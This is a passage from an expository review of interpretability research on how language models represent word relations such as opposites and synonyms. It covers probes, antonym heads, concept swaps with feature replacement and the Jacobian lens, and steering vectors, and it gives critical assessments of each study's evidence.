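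*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that some concepts, such as truthfulness, have no natural pairs of single-token words. It also notes that a single pair can represent several concepts at once, so the pair doesn't determine which concept a direction stands for. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

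### Word arithmetic inside Llama 2

Activations can also contain information that interferes with word arithmetic. The activation for "boat" may represent both that a boat floats and that the word begins with "b" and rhymes with "goat". In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether separating these kinds of information improves word arithmetic in Llama 2 7B.

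Researchers studying countries and capitals gave the model each name after the words "She travelled to", which makes clear that the name is a place. They used the activation at the name's last token as its vector. Subtracting the vector for "Greece" from the one for "Athens" and adding another country's vector should then give a vector close to that country's capital. They counted the result as correct if its nearest neighbour was the right capital.

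With the original activations, accuracy was about 50% at best. Feucht, Wallace and Bau multiplied the activations by a matrix made from the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. This raised accuracy to about the level the model reaches when prompted to complete the same analogies. A second matrix, from heads that copy tokens exactly, raised accuracy on word forms such as code/coding and dance/dancing from about 30% to about 80%.

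A linear contrast can therefore be present in an activation even when arithmetic on the whole vector often fails. The result also fits the argument about angles, since multiplying by a matrix changes which vectors are close to each other. But finding the nearest capital doesn't show that the model uses the same difference to predict the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest a possible link to work on GPT-2 Medium by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in which later layers produced a vector that, when added to the activation for "Poland", made the model output "Warsaw".

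### Four relations between words

A direction from country to capital differs from one that indicates how two words are related. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, as are "happy" and "sad", but the first pair concerns temperature and the second mood. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to identify the relation between two words in the same prompt.

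The dataset contained 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and 1,000 unrelated pairs. Each pair appeared in three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together". The probe's input was the average of a prompt's activations across all tokens. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe couldn't succeed just by memorizing words. Random guessing among the five classes would give an accuracy of 0.20.

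The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer. The last two columns give results from experiments on Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Diera and Scherp selected the 256 features with the largest weights in the probe. They added a relation's features to unrelated pairs and removed them from pairs that had the relation.

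| Relation | Example | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Switched to the relation after adding | Lost the relation after removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | happy → joyful | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 66% | 24% |
| Antonymy | happy → sad | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 79% | 62% |
| Hypernymy (more general) | dog → animal | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 69% | 35% |
| Hyponymy (more specific) | dog → beagle | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 75% | 41% |
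| None | dog → table | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | | |

In all three models, the probe identified opposites most easily and synonyms least easily. When Diera and Scherp instead compared the words' activations by cosine similarity, the differences between synonyms and opposites mostly disappeared after the first layer. The probe could still distinguish the two relations because it gave some directions more weight than others.

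Hypernymy and hyponymy are the same relation in opposite directions, so reversing a pair should swap its label. When Diera and Scherp reversed the test pairs, accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 for the original hypernym pairs and by 0.24 to 0.29 for the original hyponym pairs (from 0.89 to 0.65 in Llama). Removing the selected features also reduced the probe's margin for hyponymy about five times as much as its margin for hypernymy.

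They conclude that models represent hypernymy with many redundant features and hyponymy with a more compact set. But the paper is inconsistent about which word order counts as hypernymy. It is "dog" followed by "animal" in the dataset description, but "animal" followed by "dog" in the description of the reversal test. The figures clearly show an asymmetry, but it is less clear which word order the probe handles better. The probe could also be relying on how general each word is, rather than on a direction for the relation itself.

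The feature experiments provide little evidence about a preference shift because they did not measure the model's next-token predictions, and Diera and Scherp limit their claim accordingly. They chose features for their effect on the probe, then measured the effect on that same probe. The selection mattered, since randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect. The probe also depended on wording. Its average accuracy across Llama's layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47 with a new sentence format.

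### Is there a direction for opposites?

If all opposites differed along one direction, the vector from "cold" to "hot" would be parallel to the vector from "short" to "tall". Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, looked for such a pattern in the difference vectors of opposites and synonyms. The word vectors came from word2vec, GloVe, BERT's input layer and two OpenAI embedding models that represent a text as a single vector. None were activations from a language model predicting the next token.

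Logistic regression, which fits a single flat boundary between two groups, distinguished opposites from synonyms with an accuracy of 0.47 to 0.52 on words that weren't in its training data, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

Logistic regression could fail to separate opposites from synonyms even if all opposites differed along a shared direction. Suppose every pair of opposites differed by exactly d or −d, depending on which word came first in the list, while synonyms differed by almost nothing. The differences for opposites would lie at the two ends of a line and those for synonyms in the middle, so no single flat boundary could separate the two groups.

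A small neural network could learn that pattern easily. Its accuracy on new words was 0.64 to 0.70 for the three older sets of vectors and 0.80 to 0.85 for the OpenAI models. The vector differences therefore contain information about opposition, but the modest results for the older vectors make one shared line unlikely. Luisto also cites earlier studies that found no single direction for opposites, including one suggesting that the relevant dimensions vary from pair to pair.

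Luisto's main observation was that the difference vectors formed a curved "swirl" when the program UMAP reduced them to two dimensions. Opposites and synonyms occupied mostly separate parts of it. Luisto also included random pairings of the same words as controls, which made the pattern clearer. Logistic regression on the two-dimensional points reached 0.72 to 0.91.

The accuracy is hard to compare with that of an ordinary classifier, because UMAP used the test pairs, though not their labels, to make the projection. The swirl disappeared with cosine distance or most other projection methods. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so the pattern may partly reflect how far apart the words are rather than the direction between them. Luisto has no explanation for the shape.

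Research on grammar has found a similar difference between specific and general contrasts. In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 104 models pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's. The resulting differences were much more similar between pairs with the same specific type of error than between pairs with different types. This gap shrank by about half at each broader level of grammatical category.

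Together, these results favour separate directions for particular contrasts, such as temperature or size, over a single direction for all opposites. Replacing "cold" with "hot" could then move an activation along a consistent temperature direction without showing how the model represents opposites in general.

### Distances after a replacement

Earlier work measured how far a replacement moves a word's activation, but not in which direction. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (Periti, Cassotti and colleagues, 2024) studied how models handle words that acquire new meanings. It took 4,651 examples from a collection of English sentences with labelled word meanings and replaced a word with a synonym, an opposite, a more general word or a random word.

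They calculated the cosine distance between the activations of the original word and its replacement in BERT and two related multilingual models. For each layer, they divided this distance by the average distance for random replacements, so a value of 1 means the replacement changed the activation about as much as a random word would.

For nouns, adjectives and adverbs, synonyms and opposites both started at about 0.6 to 0.8 in the first layer and fell to about 0.5 to 0.6 in later layers. For nouns and adjectives, but not adverbs, synonyms ended up slightly closer to the original than opposites did. Replacing a noun with a more general one, such as "banana" with "fruit", changed its activation more than replacing it with an opposite did.

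A small distance is not evidence that the replacement fits the sentence. In an example from Periti and colleagues, someone burns their tongue because the coffee was too hot, and replacing "hot" with "cold" makes no sense. Like other cosine distances, their measure can't predict a preference shift. They also measured activations at the replaced word, in models that read the text on both sides of it, whereas the formula for S uses the final position of a model that reads from left to right.

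### Reversing a relation without changing the length

A change in activation can also reflect a different number of tokens or a different choice of words. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) used a stricter control for prompts such as "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?", with the possible answers "Alice" and "Bob". One edit changed "left of" to "right of", which reversed the relation and the correct answer. The other kept the relation but replaced the names with "Clara" and "David" throughout. All versions had the same number of tokens in total and in each answer.

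Eliasof measured how the activations of different tokens varied together, then compared the context's association with the correct answer to its association with the wrong one. In the late layers, reversing the relation changed this measure more than renaming the people did. This held in Pythia 2.8B (30 pairs of edits) and Qwen2.5 7B (20 pairs).

The samples are small, and the measure depends on which answer counts as correct. Suppose the association is 0.3 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so the difference is 0.2 when Alice is correct. If "right of" replaced "left of" and the activations stayed the same, Bob would become the correct answer and the difference would fall by 0.4, to −0.2. Renaming the people doesn't reverse the labels in this way, so the comparison favours the relation edit. Eliasof notes that the measure includes this change of label.

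In a separate experiment with less tightly controlled edits, some paraphrases changed the late-layer activations more than edits that changed the meaning did. Paraphrases also often had as much effect as targeted edits in the medical audits by Yang and colleagues.

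## Replacing one concept with another inside the model

A substitution test can only replace a word that is in the prompt. The word "spider" does not appear in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although a model probably needs the concept of a spider to continue with "8". To test this, researchers keep the prompt unchanged and look for the part of the model's internal state that represents the spider. They replace that part with a representation of an ant, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes to "6".

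A successful replacement inside the model is stronger evidence that the model uses a concept than a preference shift caused by changing a word in the prompt, because association alone can produce that shift. Here the text stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from the edited part of the state. An edit that merely damaged the model might make "8" less likely, but there would be no reason to expect it to make "6" in particular more likely. To produce "6", the later layers have to treat the edited state as representing an ant and supply the number of legs.

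Even so, a successful edit can be misleading. The representation of "ant" may already contain some information about "6", so the edit would insert the answer along with the concept. The edit may also work by activating a dormant pathway, as patches between two prompts sometimes do.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one experiment, they prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be a word for "big" in the same language.

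Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It approximates the layers' output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as heat or French text. The researchers traced how the active features influenced one another and the model's output, and grouped related features by hand. Because the substitute only approximates the real model, the resulting diagram of influences is a hypothesis. They settled the groups and labels first, then tested the hypothesis by changing the same features in the original model.

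The diagrams for the three languages were very similar. Features for smallness and antonyms led to features for largeness, and most of these were the same in all three languages. Separate features tracked the language and helped select the word for "big" in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

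If the model handles these parts separately, researchers should be able to replace one and keep the others. Lindsey and colleagues tried this for each part.

| Part replaced | Replacement | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym → synonym | Final token, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word operated on | small → hot | Token for "small", early layers | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
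| Language | one language → another | Final token, first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The replacement features for the operation and the word came from English prompts. The synonym features, for example, came from one asking for a synonym of "small". When Lindsey and colleagues put them into the French run, the model still answered in French. If the features had represented English words or phrases, we would expect English words in the output, so they more likely represent the operation itself.

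Switching from antonyms to synonyms is not a matter of reversing one direction, because the features for the two concepts don't point in opposite directions. The vectors they use to read the model's state all have positive dot products with one another, and the vectors they use to write to it are at most slightly opposed.

### How strong the edits had to be

The operation swap worked only when the synonym features were much more active than normal. Lindsey and colleagues set them to six times their activity in the synonym prompt. The answer began to change at about four times, and this threshold was similar in all three languages. They give these figures only for the operation swap.

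The replacement was therefore not enough at its normal strength. The features may capture only part of the model's representation of the operation, and the word for "opposite" is still in the prompt, where it can affect other parts of the model. The experiment shows that these features can control the operation in the expected way. It is weaker evidence of how much they contribute in an ordinary run, since the model may never reach such a state without intervention.

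Another experiment from the same work suggests that how strong the edit must be depends on how well the new concept fits. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the completion changed to "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with some places that aren't US states required a stronger edit, perhaps because later parts of the model were set up to process a state.

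The method also misses the central step of the antonym task. The antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which positions the attention heads read from, but the method takes the attention patterns of the original run as given, so it can't trace this step. Lindsey and colleagues treat the case as a kind of counterexample to their approach. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the method captures only a small fraction of what the model computes.

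English still seems to be the model's default output despite the shared features. The features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English words "big" and "large" than on their equivalents in other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained on different mixtures of languages: the representations were nearly identical across languages, and language-specific processing emerged in later layers. Intervening on a small set of language features also changed the output language in those models, but these features were in the last layers rather than the first few.

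### Heads that carry meanings

An attention head selects earlier positions to read from, then transforms the information it reads and adds the result to the current position. Researchers can study the transformation separately, which gives some idea of what happens in the step that Lindsey and colleagues couldn't observe.

In April 2025, Feucht, Todd, Wallace and Bau described attention heads that copy the meaning of a word. These heads copy whole words, including words made of several tokens, and work in parallel with the already known heads that copy text token by token. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The weights of the meaning-copying heads later improved word arithmetic in Llama 2.

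They also used patching to test whether the output of these heads depends on language. When they copied the output from one translation prompt into another, it carried the word's meaning but not its language, and the model could express that meaning in the language the second prompt called for. This agrees with the antonym experiment, although the two groups used different models and methods.

### Heads that map words to their opposites

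*Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models*, an exploratory forum post, describes attention heads that seem to turn a word into its opposite. The study used 54 pairs of single-token words, such as hot/cold and true/false. For each head, it multiplied each word's vector after the model's first layer by the matrix the head applies to its input, then converted the result into logits. The head's score was the number of words whose opposite had the highest logit among all 108 words.

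The best head in Pythia 1B, a model with one billion parameters, was right for a little over 60% of the words, while random guessing would be right for under 1%. Some of the errors were reasonable. For instance, the head mapped "loud" to "soft", but the list paired "loud" with "quiet".

Eleven of the 13 models, which ranged from 70 million to 3 billion parameters, appeared to have an antonym head, judging by plots of the results. An antonym head ranks a word's opposite above other related words, and one in Pythia 2.8B even lowered the logit of the word it read. In the two smallest Pythia models, the top heads instead raised the logits of all words in the same category. Such a head maps "north" to "south", but also to "east", "west" and "north" itself.

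The post suggests that these heads reverse certain directions and leave others alone. For example, suppose the vector for "hot" is (3, 1) and the vector for "cold" is (3, −1), where the first number represents temperature words in general. A head that keeps the first number and reverses the sign of the second turns "hot" into "cold". The matrices of the antonym heads had the large negative eigenvalues expected of such a reversal. But an attempt to isolate and manipulate the reversed directions was inconclusive, so this explanation remains a guess.

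The weights alone also don't show that a model uses the head. The study therefore gave four models a list of opposites, one pair per line, and replaced each head's output with its average. In two models, replacing the output of the head with the best antonym score did the most harm to the prediction of the second word in each pair. That supports the interpretation, but a list of opposites is an unusual text, and the head may do little in ordinary sentences.

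If a mechanism that promotes opposites acts in ordinary sentences, it complicates substitution tests that use opposites. In the soup prompt, a head that responds to "hot" by raising words for coldness could make "cool" more likely without any information about soup or eating. The shift in preference would reflect knowledge that the words are opposites, but no understanding of why someone would let soup cool.

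### Finding a word's vector with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a method that needs no trained features. The method looks for directions in a model's state that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on other Claude models.

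The method measures how a tiny change in the activation h at one layer would change the final activation. This relationship is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and over the current position and all later ones:

J = average of ∂h final / ∂h

With u_t for the output vector of token t, the score of the token in an activation is

score of t = u_t·(J h) = v_t·h

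The vector v_t is the direction for that token at that layer. The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity. It works well near the end of the model and poorly earlier, because activations in earlier layers are not yet in a form compatible with the output vectors.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In the question about webs, strengthening the idea of a spider makes "8" more likely. Over many different texts, that effect should mostly average out, leaving the tendency to output "spider".

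To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues work out how much of each vector the activation contains. Suppose this gives

h = 5 v_spider + 1 v_ant + rest

The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest alone:

h patched = 1 v_spider + 5 v_ant + rest

They usually apply it at every token position across a range of middle layers. A double-strength swap makes twice the change, which here gives −3 for the spider and 9 for the ant. Like the sixfold edit in the antonym experiment, this goes beyond exchanging the two values.

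### Swapping a step the model never writes down

In the question about webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the top answer from "8" to "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 such questions, each with a known hidden step. They replaced the hidden step with a random concept from the same category and counted a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the most probable token. The swap succeeded in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

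They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in Chinese. The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer. Swapping these English words for "long" and "longer" changed the output from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The edit used only English token vectors, but the model still answered in Chinese.

Another example involved planning. Given a line ending in "night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of that line. Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light", which also changed the word before the rhyme.

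Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the swaps were just inserting the answer. If the vector for "ant" worked only because it contained some "6", swapping it in should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6" directly. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the stack of layers, which is expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

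In another check, the researchers found concept vectors without using the lens. For each hidden concept, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each resulting vector into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they prevented the lens part from changing as a result, so most of the representation had little effect on these answers.

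### One swap, several questions

If a representation stands for a concept, the same edit to it should change the answers to many questions about that concept. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for France with the vector for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Each answer changed to the one for China.

The larger test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question, for 192 trials in total. The matching answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. These figures count each answer separately, so they don't measure how often a swap changed all four answers.

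These prompts contain the word being swapped, so the internal swap can be compared with replacing the word in the text. If "China" replaced "France" in the text, a capable model would almost always give China's capital. At normal strength, the internal swap produced a comparable change in less than half of the trials, so the lens vectors capture only part of what the model uses.

Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, and they tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number words.

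### Tasks that the swaps did not affect

The swaps had no effect on some uses of a concept. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
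| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spot an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to direct questions on essentially every trial but had little effect on continuing the text or spotting the foreign sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, including those where the swap gave no evidence that the model needed the word.

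A test with line lengths gave the same result. Models keep track of how many characters a line contains so they can break the next one at a similar length. When asked for the length of a line, Sonnet 4.5 answered "46", and a swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed this to "65". The swap didn't change where the model broke lines in its own text, and number words didn't appear in the lens during that line-breaking task.

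Removing many concepts at once had similarly uneven effects. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to near zero, but it hardly affected performance on judging sentiment, judging grammar or answering multiple-choice knowledge questions.

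These results matter for substitution tests because these tests measure how a model continues a text. If swapping "hot" for "cold" in the lens left the preference for "cool" over "warm" unchanged, the model could still be using the soup's temperature in a form the lens doesn't reach, so a failed swap is poor evidence that a model ignores a concept.

In the antonym experiment, replacing language features did change the language of the output, which seems to contradict the result for Spanish. A model may well represent the name of a language separately from the signals that make it write in that language, which could explain the difference. Lindsey and colleagues edited features in the first few layers that tracked signs such as a quotation mark in a French text. Gurnee and colleagues used a different model and edited the name of the language in later layers.

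### An outside replication

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the swaps of hidden steps especially convincing. He and two junior researchers tried to reproduce them on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model.

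Nanda described another way a swap could work. The vector for Paris may be roughly the vector for France plus a direction for capital cities, as in word arithmetic. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then combine "something French" with "a capital city". Swapping France for China would still change the answer to Beijing, even though the model would not have used France as an intermediate step. Nanda thinks the difference in depth between the two kinds of swap in Sonnet 4.5 counts against this explanation.

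However, the explanation may apply to Qwen. Swapping the hidden step had some effect on Qwen's answers to factual questions, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions simple enough for Qwen involved pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. The experiments with rhymes and arithmetic failed to replicate, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

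The multilingual experiments replicated, both for reading concepts and for swapping them, but Nanda is cautious about what they mean. The English and Chinese tokens for one word probably have similar vectors, so an edit with English vectors may partly edit the Chinese ones too. If so, the change from "big" to "long" shows that the two languages share directions, but not that the model translates an English thought into Chinese.

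Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the lens has one vector per token, whereas a model's concepts probably don't match its vocabulary. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have their own vector, while "sheepdog" may have none. Gurnee and colleagues accept this limitation and suspect that it explains some of the failed swaps. Nanda adds that such errors do more harm when experimenters edit the model's state than when they only read it, since an edit may remove just a fraction of a concept and add noise.

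### Steering from one word to another

The experiments so far exchanged concepts that already had a clear use in the model. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) tested how precisely an edit can change one contrast without affecting other text. It used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, instead of exchanging two amounts.

They built each vector from a pair of related nouns, such as "treasury" and "bank". GPT-4o wrote lists of clues for a word-guessing game. Both lists in a pair might contain "money" and "finance", while only one has "teller" and "account" (for "bank") and only the other has "bonds" and "reserve" (for "treasury"). With d for the steering vector,

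d = average over pairs of (activation after the "bank" clues − activation after the "treasury" clues)

The shared clues should largely cancel out, leaving what distinguishes the two words. Automatic filters removed lists that revealed the answer or that couldn't be distinguished using the model's activations. About 130 of the original 500 pairs of lists remained for each pair of nouns.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 target nouns on the beginnings of sentences, called prefixes. For the change from "treasury" to "bank", these were of three kinds:

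- **Same concept:** the prefix calls for "bank", as when someone needs a place to deposit her paycheck.
- **Related concept:** it calls for "treasury", as in "The government moved public reserves to the".
- **Unrelated concept:** it calls for something else, such as a clinic for a vaccine appointment.

GPT-4o then rated how clearly the steered text had shifted to the target concept, from 0 for no improvement to 2 for a clear shift. Wang and colleagues measured damage by how much steering raised the perplexity of the continuation. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, alongside those for a simpler vector, the difference between the two words' input vectors.

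| Prefix | Shift score (0–2) | Rise in perplexity | Shift score, simple vector | Rise in perplexity, simple vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Related concept | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Unrelated concept | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The related prefixes are the closest to a substitution, because the model would normally produce the source word, which the vector has to replace. Scores on these prefixes averaged 0.66, less than a partial shift, and ranged from 0.44 for "ambiguity" to 0.94 for "negligence". The published examples, in which "treasury" becomes "bank" and the rest of the sentence stays fluent, are therefore better than the typical result.

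The higher score for same-concept prefixes is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues chose prefixes that the unsteered model already tended to continue with the target word, and the main results include no unsteered score for comparison. But the prefixes can't account for the whole score, since the simple vector reached only 0.43 on them.

The low scores on unrelated prefixes are the more useful result because they show that the effect depended on the context, even though the added vector was always the same. With the vector for "bank" added, the model still mostly placed the vaccine appointment at a clinic, and perplexity barely rose. The simple vector did far more damage and shifted the meaning less, so a difference between middle-layer activations captured the contrast much better than a difference between input vectors. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar but slightly weaker.

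The scores measure generated text and can't be converted into a preference shift. To measure that shift, an experimenter could compare the log-odds of "bank" over "treasury" at the end of each prefix, with and without the vector. This comparison would also detect changes too small to alter the text.

Wang and colleagues then averaged the vectors for five source words with the same target, such as "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage" for "bank". The score on related prefixes rose to 0.79. The score was 0.59 for source words left out of the average, compared with 0.23 for unrelated prefixes. Wang and colleagues suggest that related words share part of their representation.

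The individual vectors for one target had cosine similarities of about 0.3 to 0.4, far above what random directions would give. All five contrasts end at the same word, and that alone makes them similar, so the similarity may come from the shared target rather than from anything the source words have in common. For example, if the vectors for "bank", "treasury" and "lender" were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the differences from "treasury" to "bank" and from "lender" to "bank" would have a cosine of 0.5.
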